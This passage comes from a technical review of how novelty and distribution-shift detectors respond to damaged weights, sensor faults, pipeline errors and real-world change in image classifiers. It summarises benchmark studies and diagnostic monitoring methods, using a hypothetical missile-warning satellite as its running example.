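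A detector that uses the network's own activations or outputs may react to altered weights. Gavarini, Stucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, used standard novelty scores to look for damaged weights in a small image classifier. The classifier had 268,346 weights of 32 bits each, and any bit could be stuck at 0 or 1, so more than 17 million faults were possible. They tested a random sample of 16,609 faults. The simplest method compared the network's highest raw class score with a threshold, and they judged its performance satisfactory.

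This method catches some hardware faults with little effort, but it makes a flag harder to interpret. An operator who takes a flag to mean "unfamiliar input" will look for the fault in the sensor or the environment, even when the input was ordinary. The method could also miss some serious faults because it flags only unusually low top scores. A damaged weight that inflated the score for "harmless" would make an input look more familiar than usual.

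Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* why detectors of this type also misjudge inputs when the weights are intact. The detectors measure whether an input produces unusual activations or an uncertain prediction, not whether it comes from a different distribution. A detector could flag a familiar heat source that looks halfway between a launch and a gas flare, even though nothing has changed.

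The opposite error occurs when a new object has the features that the network already uses. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard distance-based score ranked a random dog as more novel than a random familiar image only 53.7% of the time (chance would be 50%). The network's training had not required it to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. A network trained only to separate launches from harmless heat sources may likewise have no features that distinguish a hypersonic glider from a rocket.

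Plausible pipeline errors often change the input too little to raise a flag. The simple detector described each heat source by its duration and brightness, and its threshold was 1.2. Suppose a launch should match the training example at (2.0, 3.0) exactly, but a wrong scale removes a tenth of its brightness. The detector then receives (2.0, 2.7) and gives it a score of at most 0.3. The scale would have to remove more than 40% of the brightness before the detector flagged this launch. A stale frame can be even harder to detect from its score, because it is a genuine image and gets the same score as it did the first time.

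Concept change can leave the inputs as they were, as with the retired missile that becomes a satellite launcher. The total variation distance is then 0, and no test on any number of images can detect the change better than guessing. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports simulations of pure concept change in which none of the monitoring measures changed at all. The simulations changed only the labels, so the measures could not have changed, and the result mostly confirms that the software worked.

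Meaning and appearance often change together, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that monitors can detect such mixed changes without labels. The converted missile might fly from a commercial launch site that never appeared in the training images, and the detector might flag the new background. But it would flag that background in the same way if the country had moved its armed missiles there.

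### When causes leave different traces

If two causes affect the data differently, engineers can often tell them apart by using more than one number. Suppose a layer of a network has ten activations, each normally equal to 1. One fault raises a single activation by 5, and another raises all ten by 0.5. Both faults raise the total from 10 to 15, so a score based on the total is the same for both. The largest activation is 6 with the first fault and 1.5 with the second, so engineers can use it to tell them apart.

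Geissler and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. Flipped bits in memory typically changed a few activations by a large amount, while noise, blur and low contrast changed many activations slightly. They recorded eleven points along the distribution of activity in each layer and trained a decision tree on examples of each fault. Among faults that changed the network's output, the tree separated memory faults from input faults with an average precision above 95% and an average recall (the share of actual cases it found) above 94% for all eight combinations of network and training data.

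This is strong evidence that a monitor can distinguish a damaged model from a damaged input, at least for faults like those in its training examples. The monitor doesn't distinguish sensor faults from environmental conditions, because its "noise" category covers both electrical noise and low light. It would also assign an unfamiliar fault to one of its existing categories.

A monitor can collect evidence about the cause and then discard it. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a hardware monitor that checks eight quantities, including the average and spread of the input, the largest activation in one layer and the network's confidence. It raises a flag if any of them leaves its normal range. The monitor checks each quantity separately because, if the deviations were added together, seven normal quantities could hide one abnormal one. But the flag doesn't identify the type of threat.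 Recording which quantity left its range would at least narrow the search. For example, damaged weights can't alter the average brightness of the input, so an abnormal average suggests that the problem arose before the input reached the model.

Several measurements together also help to classify unfamiliar inputs. Jaziri and colleagues used a generative model to remove artificial noise from each image and compared the results in several ways at several noise levels. After training on labeled examples, their method correctly named the kind of unfamiliar image 71% of the time in one test, while single scores managed 32% to 53%. A combination of ordinary scores also reached 71%, so most of that gain came from using several scores. On a larger image collection, their method reached 62% and the combination 34%. However, the kinds it named, such as butterflies, handwritten digits and images with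 blacked-out pixels, aren't causes. Black pixels could come from a dead patch of detector, a lost transmission or an object in front of the lens.

A sequence of inputs can identify the cause more reliably than a single image can. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) calls it arguably impossible to establish a change in distribution from one sample. In the example with stripes, the error probabilities under the two faults added up to at least 50% when the engineers had only one image. If they instead collect ten independent images and name the sensor when at least four have stripes, they will be wrong about 5% of the time under a sensor fault and about 1% of the time under a pipeline fault. Ten novelty scores would not help them distinguish the faults, because the scores have the same distribution under both.

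Sateesan and Dushku distinguish persistent causes, such as corrupted weights or continuing sensor degradation, from transient ones, such as a single odd input. If flags continue for a week, a passing scene is unlikely to be the cause. But corrupted weights, a degraded sensor and a new missile that has entered service all persist, so duration alone can't identify the cause.

A uniform loss of sensitivity and a wrong brightness scale produce identical images, so even an endless sequence of images can't show which one occurred. Real detectors usually age unevenly, however, and comparing individual pixels over several months might reveal the difference.

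The table below assumes that engineers have every input and every score in order, but no second sensor, processing records or correct labels.

| Cause | Does the input change? | Does the novelty score react? | Can the cause be named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | No | Not if it uses only the input; sometimes if it uses activations or outputs | Not from the score; sometimes from the pattern of activations, and a checksum can confirm damage to stored weights |
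| Fault after the model | No | No | No |
| Sensor: stuck or dead pixels | Yes, at fixed positions | If the marks are conspicuous | Often, if the scene moves across the detector |
| Sensor: slow drift or lost gain | Yes, slightly at first | Often not until the error is large | Only if the detector ages unevenly or leaves other marks |
| Pipeline: impossible values | Yes | Usually | Sometimes, if the values suggest a particular error, such as Celsius read as kelvin |
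| Pipeline: plausible wrong scale | Yes | Often not | No, because lost gain can look identical |
| Pipeline: stale frames | An old image replaces the new one | No | Usually, because successive frames match exactly |
| World: new kind of object | Yes | Only if it differs in features that the detector uses | Rarely from one image; sometimes from repeated, consistent sightings |
| World: known objects in new conditions | Yes | Often | Sometimes, if the flags follow a season or region |
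| World: changed frequencies | The mix changes, but individual images look familiar | Not for single images; the daily average may move | Sometimes, from counts over time |
| World: familiar appearance, new meaning | No | No | No |

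## What do novelty detectors react to in experiments?

A novelty score alone isn't enough to identify the cause of a change, because different causes can produce the same score. A detector might still react much more strongly to some causes than to others, and researchers have measured whether detectors do. Most of their experiments use photographs of everyday objects and compare reactions to a new kind of object with reactions to a familiar object under new conditions. Only one of the experiments below controls the camera.

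The usual measure of a novelty detector is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. A detector below 50% tends to give familiar images higher novelty scores than novel ones.

Nearly all of these studies use the same simple baseline, the top-probability detector, which dates from 2016. A classifier's last step turns its raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and this detector treats an image as novel if the highest probability is low.

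### The same pictures under different exposures

The test by Baek and colleagues comes closest to addressing whether the fault is in the sensor or the environment. They showed 2,000 photographs from 200 classes on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen, with two ceiling lamps on and then off. In each lighting condition, the camera took five shots of each photograph with automatic exposure and the rest with preset values for sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture. They used 64 preset combinations for half of the photographs and 27 for the other half. The resulting collection, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images.

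Every image shows an object from a known class, so a detector of new classes should rate them all as familiar, while a detector of changed conditions should rate most of them as novel. The scores spread across the whole range from familiar to novel, which fits neither pattern.

That spread would be useful if the images with high scores were the ones the classifier got wrong. Baek and colleagues checked this on the 54 combinations of lamps and preset camera values in the second half of the collection. For the top-probability detector and another older method, average novelty rose as accuracy fell, roughly as an engineer would want. ViM is a 2022 detector that combines the network's internal activations with its class scores. But ViM's novelty scores moved sharply toward "familiar" at settings where accuracy approached zero, so it accepted many images the classifier had mislabeled.

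Yet ViM was the best of the five detectors at finding new classes, so a team that chose its detector by the standard tests would have picked one of the two worst for a badly set camera.

The study also measured how much accuracy depends on the camera. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly labeled 86.3% of the original photographs, 32.2% of the pictures taken with automatic exposure, and 80.1% of those taken with the best combination of preset settings. The model's weights were the same throughout, so changing the camera settings was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy.

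The team picked the best setting by its accuracy on the test images, so an engineer who had to choose in advance might do worse than 80.1%. A glowing screen in a dark room is also an unusual subject for automatic exposure. Larger networks with more varied training lost less accuracy. The biggest version of DINOv2, with 1.1 billion parameters, fell from 94.7% to 84.3% and recovered to 94.2%. But the camera settings still mattered a great deal. A network with 5 million parameters scored 83.8% at its best setting, while one with 632 million scored 79.1% under automatic exposure.

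The camera settings that worked best for the network sometimes produced images so pale that a person would struggle to recognize the object. An operator who judged the camera by eye could easily mistake a working setting for a bad one and change it.

Results from digitally altered pictures may not carry over to real cameras. When Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with aggressive digital alterations, its accuracy on a standard set of digitally corrupted images rose from 51.0% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell slightly, from 49.6% to 49.1%.

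ImageNet-ES doesn't test sensor degradation. A camera at very high ISO produces noise, but it is working as designed, and none of the settings imitates a sensor that has aged for ten years.

### New objects or new conditions?

Three comparisons published between 2022 and 2024 tested which kind of change the detectors respond to. These comparisons are somewhat dated, because networks and detectors have changed since, but the experimental designs explain why earlier results looked so good.

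The traditional test trains a network on handwritten digits and then shows it letters or pictures of clothing. The top-probability detector does well, with an AUROC of 88.8% for letters and 99.4% for clothing. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added digits from two other sources, including photographed house numbers. They counted these as familiar because a good digit classifier ought to read them. The AUROC fell to 32.5% for letters and 39.7% for clothing, which means the detector usually rated a letter or a piece of clothing as more familiar than a digit.

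They also built a score using only the average and spread of the activations in the network's first layer. These reflect an image's style, such as its contrast and texture, and contain very little information about the object in it. The score reached at least 99.7% on the traditional test for every kind of novel image, so a detector could pass that test with almost no information about what the images showed.

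The results were more worrying in their medical example, where they trained a classifier to find COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one Spanish source and also counted chest X-rays from two other sources as familiar. The top-probability detector ranked a bone X-ray as more novel than a chest X-ray only 32% of the time, and a CT scan as more novel only 11% of the time.

The remedy they propose is to subtract the style. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image's features in the last layers, which mix content and style, and let $p(x_n)$ be the probability of its first-layer style statistics. If content and style are independent, $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$, where $x_s$ is the content, and so

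$$\log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

After style is subtracted, a low value means unfamiliar content. Subtracting style raised the AUROC to 96.7% for letters and 99.5% for CT scans, but only to 52.5% for small photographs of animals and vehicles mixed in with the X-rays, which is hardly better than guessing. It also makes sense only if changes of style are harmless. In the missile classifier's images, a degrading sensor would probably show up first in the part that is subtracted.

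In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) aimed to introduce new classes with as little change of conditions as possible. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and many image classifiers train on 1,000 of its classes. The team took new classes from the rest of the collection, removed any that overlapped with the original 1,000, and spent 26 hours checking the remainder by eye. This left 31,807 images from 637 classes. They then ran nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the detectors.

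| Detector | New classes against ordinary photographs of known classes | New classes against sketches of known classes | Wrongly against correctly labeled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 79.8% | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Highest raw class score | 80.5% | 41.0% | 84.1% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 31.8% | 82.5% |
| Distance to nearest neighbors | 59.3% | 26.3% | 55.0% |

The middle column is the clearest evidence that the detectors respond to changed conditions. All nine detectors scored below 50%, so they usually rated a sketch of a known object as more novel than a photograph of an unknown one. The nearest-neighbor detector, which is closely related to the simple distance check in the missile example, did so 74% of the time.

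The first column shows that the newer methods had gained little. A detector called ASH led the top-probability detector by 5.5 points on an older collection of new classes, but trailed it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD. Its earlier lead apparently came from differences in how people had gathered the pictures.

Two smaller experiments support this. In one, the team zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still gave the right answer with 98% confidence, but ViM rated the zoomed picture as more familiar than only 62% of the new-class images, down from 99% before the zoom.

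The other experiment used networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so no image should count as familiar or novel, and every AUROC should be near 50%. It was near 50% for the new classes, but the detectors rated blurred images as novel and noisy images as *familiar*. Some of the reaction to blur and noise must therefore come from the network's arithmetic rather than from anything it learned, and a noisier sensor may not raise the novelty score.

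Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested detection of changed conditions and of new classes separately, each against ordinary photographs of known classes. With a ResNet-50, the top-probability detector scored 80.5% on artistic renderings of known objects and between 75.0% and 80.2% on new classes. The energy score, which combines all the raw class scores into one number, raised the result for renderings to 87.0% but barely changed the result for new classes. As in ImageNet-OOD, the newer score mainly improved detection of changed conditions.

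However, on photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions, the same two detectors reached only 64.6% and 68.1%, well below their results for new classes. These corruptions resemble the effects of a degraded sensor more closely than paintings and sketches do. So the finding that detectors flag changed conditions more readily than new objects may not hold for the mild, gradual changes an aging instrument produces.

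Wang and colleagues also looked at where in the network a change first appears. New classes from the same collection as the training images produced nearly normal activations in the early layers and unusual ones only later. Photographs of house numbers, shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles, produced unusual activations from the start, which in some cases became more normal in later layers. A detector that uses only the last layer can miss images whose activations become more normal in this way.

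Their other main result concerns Outlier Exposure, a method that trains the network on examples of unfamiliar images to give every class the same probability. On the small traditional tests, this raised the average AUROC from 94.4% to 98.6%. On the large ones, it lowered the average from 82.7% to 78.9% or 71.5%, depending on which unfamiliar images the team used. In the small tests, the unfamiliar images used for training closely resembled the ones used for testing.

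### Have larger networks solved the problem?

Networks trained on far more data learn more features, but in tests by Li and colleagues in 2025, which included ImageNet-OOD, those features still did not fully separate new objects from known ones. For each network, they trained a second, simple classifier on the internal features, using labeled examples of both the known and the new classes. A real detector has no labeled examples of the new classes, so the result is a rough upper limit for any detector that uses those features. Even with the largest DINOv2, the limit was more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, and the best real detector scored well below that limit.

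Much of that remaining gap came from features that don't help. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best separated one particular set of new images, a standard distance-based score improved by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for one set made the detector worse at finding others, so engineers can't pick the right features unless they know what sort of novelty to expect.

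Li and colleagues call the 5-point shortfall irreducible. That claim is a little strong, because their second classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might have separated more of the images. A detector that actually reached 95% would also be quite useful. Their point about choosing features seems more serious, since a larger network doesn't remove that problem.

One popular remedy is to add an "anything else" class. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

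Another remedy is to model the normal data directly and flag whatever the model considers improbable. By Bayes' rule, though, the odds that an input is novel depend on two densities:

$$\frac{P(\text{novel} \mid x)}{P(\text{normal} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{novel})}{p(x \mid \text{normal})} \times \frac{P(\text{novel})}{P(\text{normal})}$$

A model of normal data supplies only the denominator of the first fraction. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers. Normal data follow a bell curve around 0 and novel data follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A detector that treats larger numbers as more novel reaches 92%, even though it implies a badly wrong model of the normal data. It does better because the novel numbers tend to be larger, which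 can't be learned from the normal data alone.

### Novel but correctly labeled

A classifier's fitness depends on whether it gets its labels right, and the last column of the ImageNet-OOD table measures how well each detector finds wrong labels. The old top-probability detector beat all eight others on this measure. The detector that uses the highest raw class score was 0.7 points better at finding new classes but 2.8 points worse at finding wrong labels. Both detectors rated the new classes about the same. The raw-score detector's apparent gain came from giving higher familiarity ratings to pictures of known classes that the classifier had mislabeled, whereas an operator needs those pictures flagged.

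Wang and colleagues suggest a measure that counts an image as correctly handled if the detector accepts it and the classifier's label is right, or if the detector rejects it and the label would have been wrong. Averaged over all thresholds, the top-probability detector scored 0.661 and the energy score 0.655. The difference is tiny, but the more elaborate energy score again brought no gain.

A medical study illustrates the gap between novelty and error. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a model that detects tumors in small patches of stained tissue, keeping its weights frozen. Three hospitals that used the same type of scanner served as the reference, and two others, each with a different scanner, represented new customers.

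The data from both new hospitals had shifted greatly by every measure. Two of the measures were about 25 times as large as the ordinary variation within the reference data. A third, the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the normal spread of each feature, was about 130 times as large for the first new hospital and 270 times for the second.

At the first hospital, the probability that the model would rate a tumor patch as more suspicious than a normal one fell by about 25 percentage points. At the second hospital, which was further from the reference by Mahalanobis distance, the same probability rose by 3 to 6 points. An engineer who used that distance to decide which site needed attention first would have chosen the wrong one.

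The model's own confidence was a better guide. If $p_i$ is the probability of a tumor that the model gives for patch $i$, Guan and Zhou's index is

$$C = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| p_i - 0.5 \right|$$

The index is 1 if the model is always certain and 0 if the model is always undecided. It fell by about 0.05 at the first hospital and rose by about 0.1 at the second.

This is encouraging, but it rests on two hospitals. The study reports 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each, but neither hospital supplied 100,000 patches, so the batches must overlap and their close agreement adds little evidence. The index would also miss confident mistakes. A missile classifier that always answered "harmless" with full certainty would score a perfect 1. Such mistakes are common with new classes. Across 14 image classifiers, Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores failed to flag more than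 60% of novel images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

The cause of the drop at the first hospital is still unknown. The hospitals differed in both staining and scanners, and the shift measures reacted to the combined difference.

A comparison from November 2026 is closer to the satellite example. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks to recognize types of scene, such as coastlines, in aerial images. They then tested the networks on two other collections of aerial images, using only the classes the collections shared. Accuracy fell from 97–99% to 84–93%.

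Six detectors that score one image at a time detected little of this. For one network and the harder of the two collections, their AUROC ranged from 71% to 77%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, they also accepted 83% to 88% of the shifted ones. The top-probability detector, with an AUROC of 72%, was about as good as most of the newer ones.

A perfect novelty detector would have flagged every image from the new collection, including the 84% that the classifier labeled correctly. If a human had reviewed every flagged image, the time spent on that 84% would have been wasted.

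Statistical tests on groups of images generally did better. Almansour and Tonguz collected windows of 16, 32 or 64 images and compared their features with those of the reference data. Larger windows mostly improved detection, though one test found the shift reliably with only 16 images. But at 10,000 heat sources a day, the missile satellite would need about nine minutes on average to fill a window of 64. That is far too slow for judging a single launch, but fast enough for noticing a detector that has started to fail.

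The new collections differed from the training images in geography, equipment and much else. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that their test mixes these causes, so they can't attribute the loss to any one of them.

### Can a detector learn the kind of change?

The diffusion-based method of Jaziri and colleagues, in which a generative model removes artificial noise from an image, is an attempt to get more than "novel" out of a monitor. Each comparison of a noisy image with its cleaned version uses several measures, including the difference between pixels, the preservation of local structure, and texture. If $x_\sigma$ is the image with noise of strength $\sigma$ and $D_\sigma$ is the model's cleaning step, measure $m$ contributes the number

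$$\phi_\sigma^{(m)}(x) = d^{(m)}\left(x_\sigma,\, D_\sigma(x_\sigma)\right)$$

Together, the numbers form a profile of the image, and the hope is that different kinds of change produce different profiles. For example, an image with a black patch might stand out in local structure, and one with a new kind of object in a measure of overall appearance.

The method is good, but not outstanding, at plain novelty detection. It reached an average AUROC of 74% with ImageNet as the familiar data, against 65% for the best older scoring method in the same test. With a smaller collection, it reached 83%, while the best older method reached 84%. It also needs much more computation, because the generative model has to run at several noise levels for each image.

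It named the kind of change correctly 62% of the time on ImageNet and 71% on the smaller collection, but it needed labeled examples of each kind. Jaziri and colleagues also tried it without labels, giving a clustering program only the number of kinds, which was five. The resulting groups matched the real ones 48% of the time on ImageNet and 51% on the smaller collection, compared with about 20% for guessing. On ImageNet, that was twice as good as a combination of ordinary scores. On the smaller collection, the Mahalanobis distance alone reached 49%, so the full profile added only about two percentage points.

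The need for examples seriously limits fault-finding. Engineers could simulate a wrong brightness scale or a dead patch of pixels and train the method to recognize them, but they could not do this for a rocket that nobody has seen.

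## Can several monitors together tell the causes apart?

Engineers can use several monitors, each watching a different part of the system, and infer the cause from which ones react, instead of training one monitor to recognize each kind of change.

Teams that run machine learning systems want a way to tell the causes apart. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that they detect shifts easily but struggle to distinguish technical failures from harmless change. To find out which it is, they often ask an analyst who follows current events in the business. One practitioner called the outside environment "a complex black-box system".

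### Two monitors on a taxiing aircraft

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, a paper from Stanford University, tests the idea in a flight simulator. A neural network takes images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft and estimates how far the aircraft is from the runway's centerline and how far its heading is off. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft. One monitor receives the images and another receives the estimates.

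A degraded camera should change the images but not how the aircraft wanders about the centerline. A new airport also changes the images, but its runway may be wider, so the aircraft may wander further. So if only the monitor on the images reacts, the likely cause is the camera, and if the monitor on the estimates reacts, the likely cause is a new environment.

Each monitor contains a small network that has learned to pick the more recent of two items. If nothing has changed, it can only guess and will be right half the time. To turn its answers into an alarm, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the next answer will be right. After $n$ answers, $S_n$ of them right, the gambler has

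$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}$$

dollars. A right answer multiplies the money by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The average of these factors is 1, so on pure guesses the gambler expects neither to win nor to lose. A process with this property is a martingale, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The monitor raises an alert at 100, which takes 13 right answers in a row.

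The Stanford team simulated sensor degradation by adding increasing random noise to the images, and a new environment by switching to images of Kennedy airport in New York. Over 100 trials, the alert came after an average of 14.9 steps for noise and 21.7 for the new airport, compared with 38.1 and 62.8 for an older martingale method. Neither method raised a false alert. The network can be wrong at most once if it is to reach the alert threshold of 100 within 15 steps, so the noise was evidently very easy to recognize.

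A later experiment in the paper added a monitor for brightness and recorded how long each monitor took to react to each change:

| Change | Image monitor | Estimate monitor | Brightness monitor | Matching monitor fired first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 15.5 steps | 26.2 steps | No alert | 100% of trials |
| New airport | 22.7 steps | 16.4 steps | No alert | 100% of trials |
| Brightness halved | 23.0 steps | 28.8 steps | 17.7 steps | 89% of trials |

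The image and estimate monitors both eventually fire for every change, because noisy images lead to bad estimates and a new airport looks different as well as having a different runway. The diagnosis therefore depends on which monitor fires first. It was always right for noise and for the new airport, but for the airport the estimate monitor was first by only about six steps. In the paper's first experiment the airport alert took 21.7 steps, and if the estimate monitor had been that slow here, it would have fired only one step before the image monitor.

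The order also depends on how the team produced the changes. The team gave the aircraft a wider path at the new airport, to suit the wider runway, so the estimates were bound to change. At an airport with a runway of the old width, only the images might change, and the rule would then wrongly attribute the change to a camera fault. A camera knocked slightly to one side could lead to the opposite mistake, where a camera fault is attributed to the environment, because it would bias the estimates immediately.

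The team also tested the method on real hardware, a small robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and steers toward a docking target. The alerts again came quickly, after 23.5 steps for degradation and 18.2 for a new environment. But the new environment was a starting point about a meter from the old one, and the degradation in both experiments was noise added to good images, not images from a camera that had deteriorated.

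The brightness monitor is more specific, since it did not respond to the other two changes. To build it, the team searched a standard image network for the layer that reacted fastest to a change in brightness. But either an overcast sky or a less sensitive detector could cause such a change, so the monitor does not identify the cause.

### What a wrong remedy costs

The Stanford paper also measured the effect of acting on the diagnosis. The right remedy is to replace the camera if it has degraded, or to retrain the network with extra weight on recent images if the airport is new. The table gives the mean squared error of the network's estimates, which was 0.17 before either change. "Wrong remedy" means the remedy for the other cause.

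| Change | No remedy | Retraining with equal weights | Wrong remedy | Right remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor degradation | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

Replacing a healthy camera at a new airport is a worse mistake than retraining on noisy images. Retraining cuts the error by about half, at least until someone repairs the camera, while replacing the healthy camera achieves almost nothing.

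Suppose the diagnosis is uncertain, and let $p$ be the probability that the camera is at fault. Replacing the camera gives an expected error of $0.175p + 0.759(1-p)$, and weighted retraining gives $0.428p + 0.225(1-p)$. Replacement is better only if $p$ exceeds about 0.68. Going by error alone, retraining first is therefore the better choice even when the camera is slightly more likely than not to be the cause. Prices would shift that threshold, and replacement may not be possible for a detector in orbit.

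In another simulation, the team compared its monitors with scheduled maintenance, which applied every remedy at fixed intervals. Changes arrived at random, on average once every 100 steps, and the aircraft left the runway if nobody applied a remedy within 45 steps. Maintenance every 100 steps led to an average of 5.6 crashes per 1,000 steps. Maintenance every 50 steps gave a lower average error than the monitors (0.248 against 0.281) but still led to 3.8 crashes per 1,000 steps. There were no crashes with the monitors. Since the schedule always included the right remedy, its crashes were caused by late responses, and they don't show how harmful a wrong diagnosis would be.

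### Estimating prevalence and testing again

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) at Imperial College London try to tell whether a batch of new medical images differs from the reference images because disease has become more or less common (prevalence shift), because the images themselves look different (covariate shift), or both. They run two kinds of statistical test, adjust the reference data, and run the tests again, whereas the Stanford method places monitors at different points in the system. Their method needs no correct labels for the new images.

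It begins by checking whether anything has changed. An output test compares the probabilities that the diagnostic model assigns to each class, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions in the old and new data. A feature test compares the images themselves, after a separate network has reduced each one to a list of numbers $z$. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{\kappa(z_{\text{old}}, z'_{\text{old}})} + \overline{\kappa(z_{\text{new}}, z'_{\text{new}})} - 2\,\overline{\kappa(z_{\text{old}}, z_{\text{new}})}$$

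Here $\kappa$ measures the similarity between two images, equal to 1 if their numbers are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart, and the bars denote averages over pairs. The result is about 0 if the old and new images resemble each other as much as images within each set do. The method shuffles the old and new images together many times to find how large a value chance alone would produce.

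If either test finds a difference, the method estimates how common each class is in the new data. Let $w_i$ be the new share of class $i$ divided by its old share, and let $\hat p(i \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives class $i$ for image $x$. The method looks for the ratios that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

$$P_{\text{old}}(i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{new}} \frac{\hat p(i \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\, \hat p(j \mid x)}$$

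where $m$ is the number of new images. Suppose half of the old images showed pneumonia, and the model gives every image a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1. In the new data, 26% of the images get 0.9 and 74% get 0.1. If 20% of the new images show pneumonia, then $w$ is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ for pneumonia and $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ for healthy images. The formula gives

$$0.26 \times \frac{0.9}{0.52} + 0.74 \times \frac{0.1}{1.48} = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5$$

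which matches the old share, so 20% is the estimate.

The method then draws a new reference set from the old images, with 20% pneumonia, and repeats the feature test. If the difference has disappeared, the diagnosis is prevalence shift. If it remains, the images have changed in appearance (covariate shift), and the output test shows whether prevalence has changed as well. If the outputs differed before the adjustment but no longer do, the diagnosis is a mixture of both shifts. Otherwise it is covariate shift alone.

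The scheme works because the two tests are sensitive to different changes. The output test detected fewer than 5% of the team's changes to the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. With 250 mammography exams, it detected 25% of scanner changes, while feature tests using any trained network detected at least 80%. The feature tests detected fewer than half of the changes in prevalence, and the output test did much better.

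The feature test's results also depended on which network supplied the features. The diagnostic model's own features were poor at revealing a change in the proportion of women, presumably because its training had discarded information that didn't help detect pneumonia. Networks trained without labels did better, even one trained only on ordinary photographs.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the whole procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, drawing 200 random samples for each setting. On average it identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. It identified 89% of acquisition shifts with 500 images (or 250 mammography exams of four images each), and 85% of mixed shifts with 1,000 images. In the hardest mixed case, where both prevalence and the proportion of women changed in one X-ray collection, it identified 75% of shifts.

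These are good results for a method without labels, but its prevalence estimate is valid only if each class still looks the same. Suppose a new scanner makes pneumonia harder to see, and the model outputs 0.9 for 26% of images instead of half, though half the patients still have pneumonia. The method would again estimate a prevalence of 20%. After the adjustment, the outputs would match but the features would not, so the method would diagnose a mixed shift even though only the scanner had changed.

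A more serious limitation, which Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method can't distinguish a changed scanner from a changed patient population, because both count as covariate shift. The retinal photographs in the test data came from India, France and the United States and were taken with equipment ranging from high-quality cameras to phones, so a change in the mix of sources changed both the patients and the instruments. The satellite's engineers would have the same difficulty telling an aging detector from a summer landscape. The method also has no category for new classes, so it would probably classify hypersonic gliders as covariate shift too, if enough of them appeared for it to detect a shift.

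### Adding the correct labels

Neither method described so far can detect when familiar images change meaning, as when a retired missile becomes a satellite launcher. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) presents a monitor that can, if someone supplies correct labels for both the old and the new data.

The monitor pools an old and a new batch of labeled examples and trains two classifiers to say which batch an example came from. One receives the input $X$ alone. The other receives the input and its correct label $Y$. If $Z$ is the batch, the information that an example carries about $Z$ splits exactly into two parts:

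$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y \mid X)$$

The term $I(Z; X)$, or $I_x$, measures how far the inputs have moved. The term $I(Z; Y \mid X)$, which Oda calls $D$, measures how much the label adds once the input is known. If the correct label for each input is the same as before, the label adds nothing, so $D$ is zero however far the inputs have moved.

The classifiers' average penalties give estimates of both $I_x$ and $D$. The penalty for one example is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the classifier gave to the true batch. A classifier that always answers 50% has an average penalty of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. $I_x$ is 0.693 minus the average penalty of the input-only classifier, and $D$ is that classifier's average penalty minus the average penalty of the one that also receives labels.

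Suppose the images are the same as before, but a tenth of them now have a different correct label. The input-only classifier's average penalty can't go below 0.693, so $I_x$ is 0. The other classifier can identify the batch with certainty for that tenth of the images, so its average penalty is $0.9 \times 0.693 = 0.624$. $D$ is therefore 0.069, and dividing it by $\ln 2$ gives the share of images whose label changed, 10%.

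*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026), a companion paper with the proofs, tests this on forest-cover data. Oda swapped two easily confused forest types in a region containing 22% of the data. Every input monitor read zero, and $D$ rose to nine times its statistical uncertainty.

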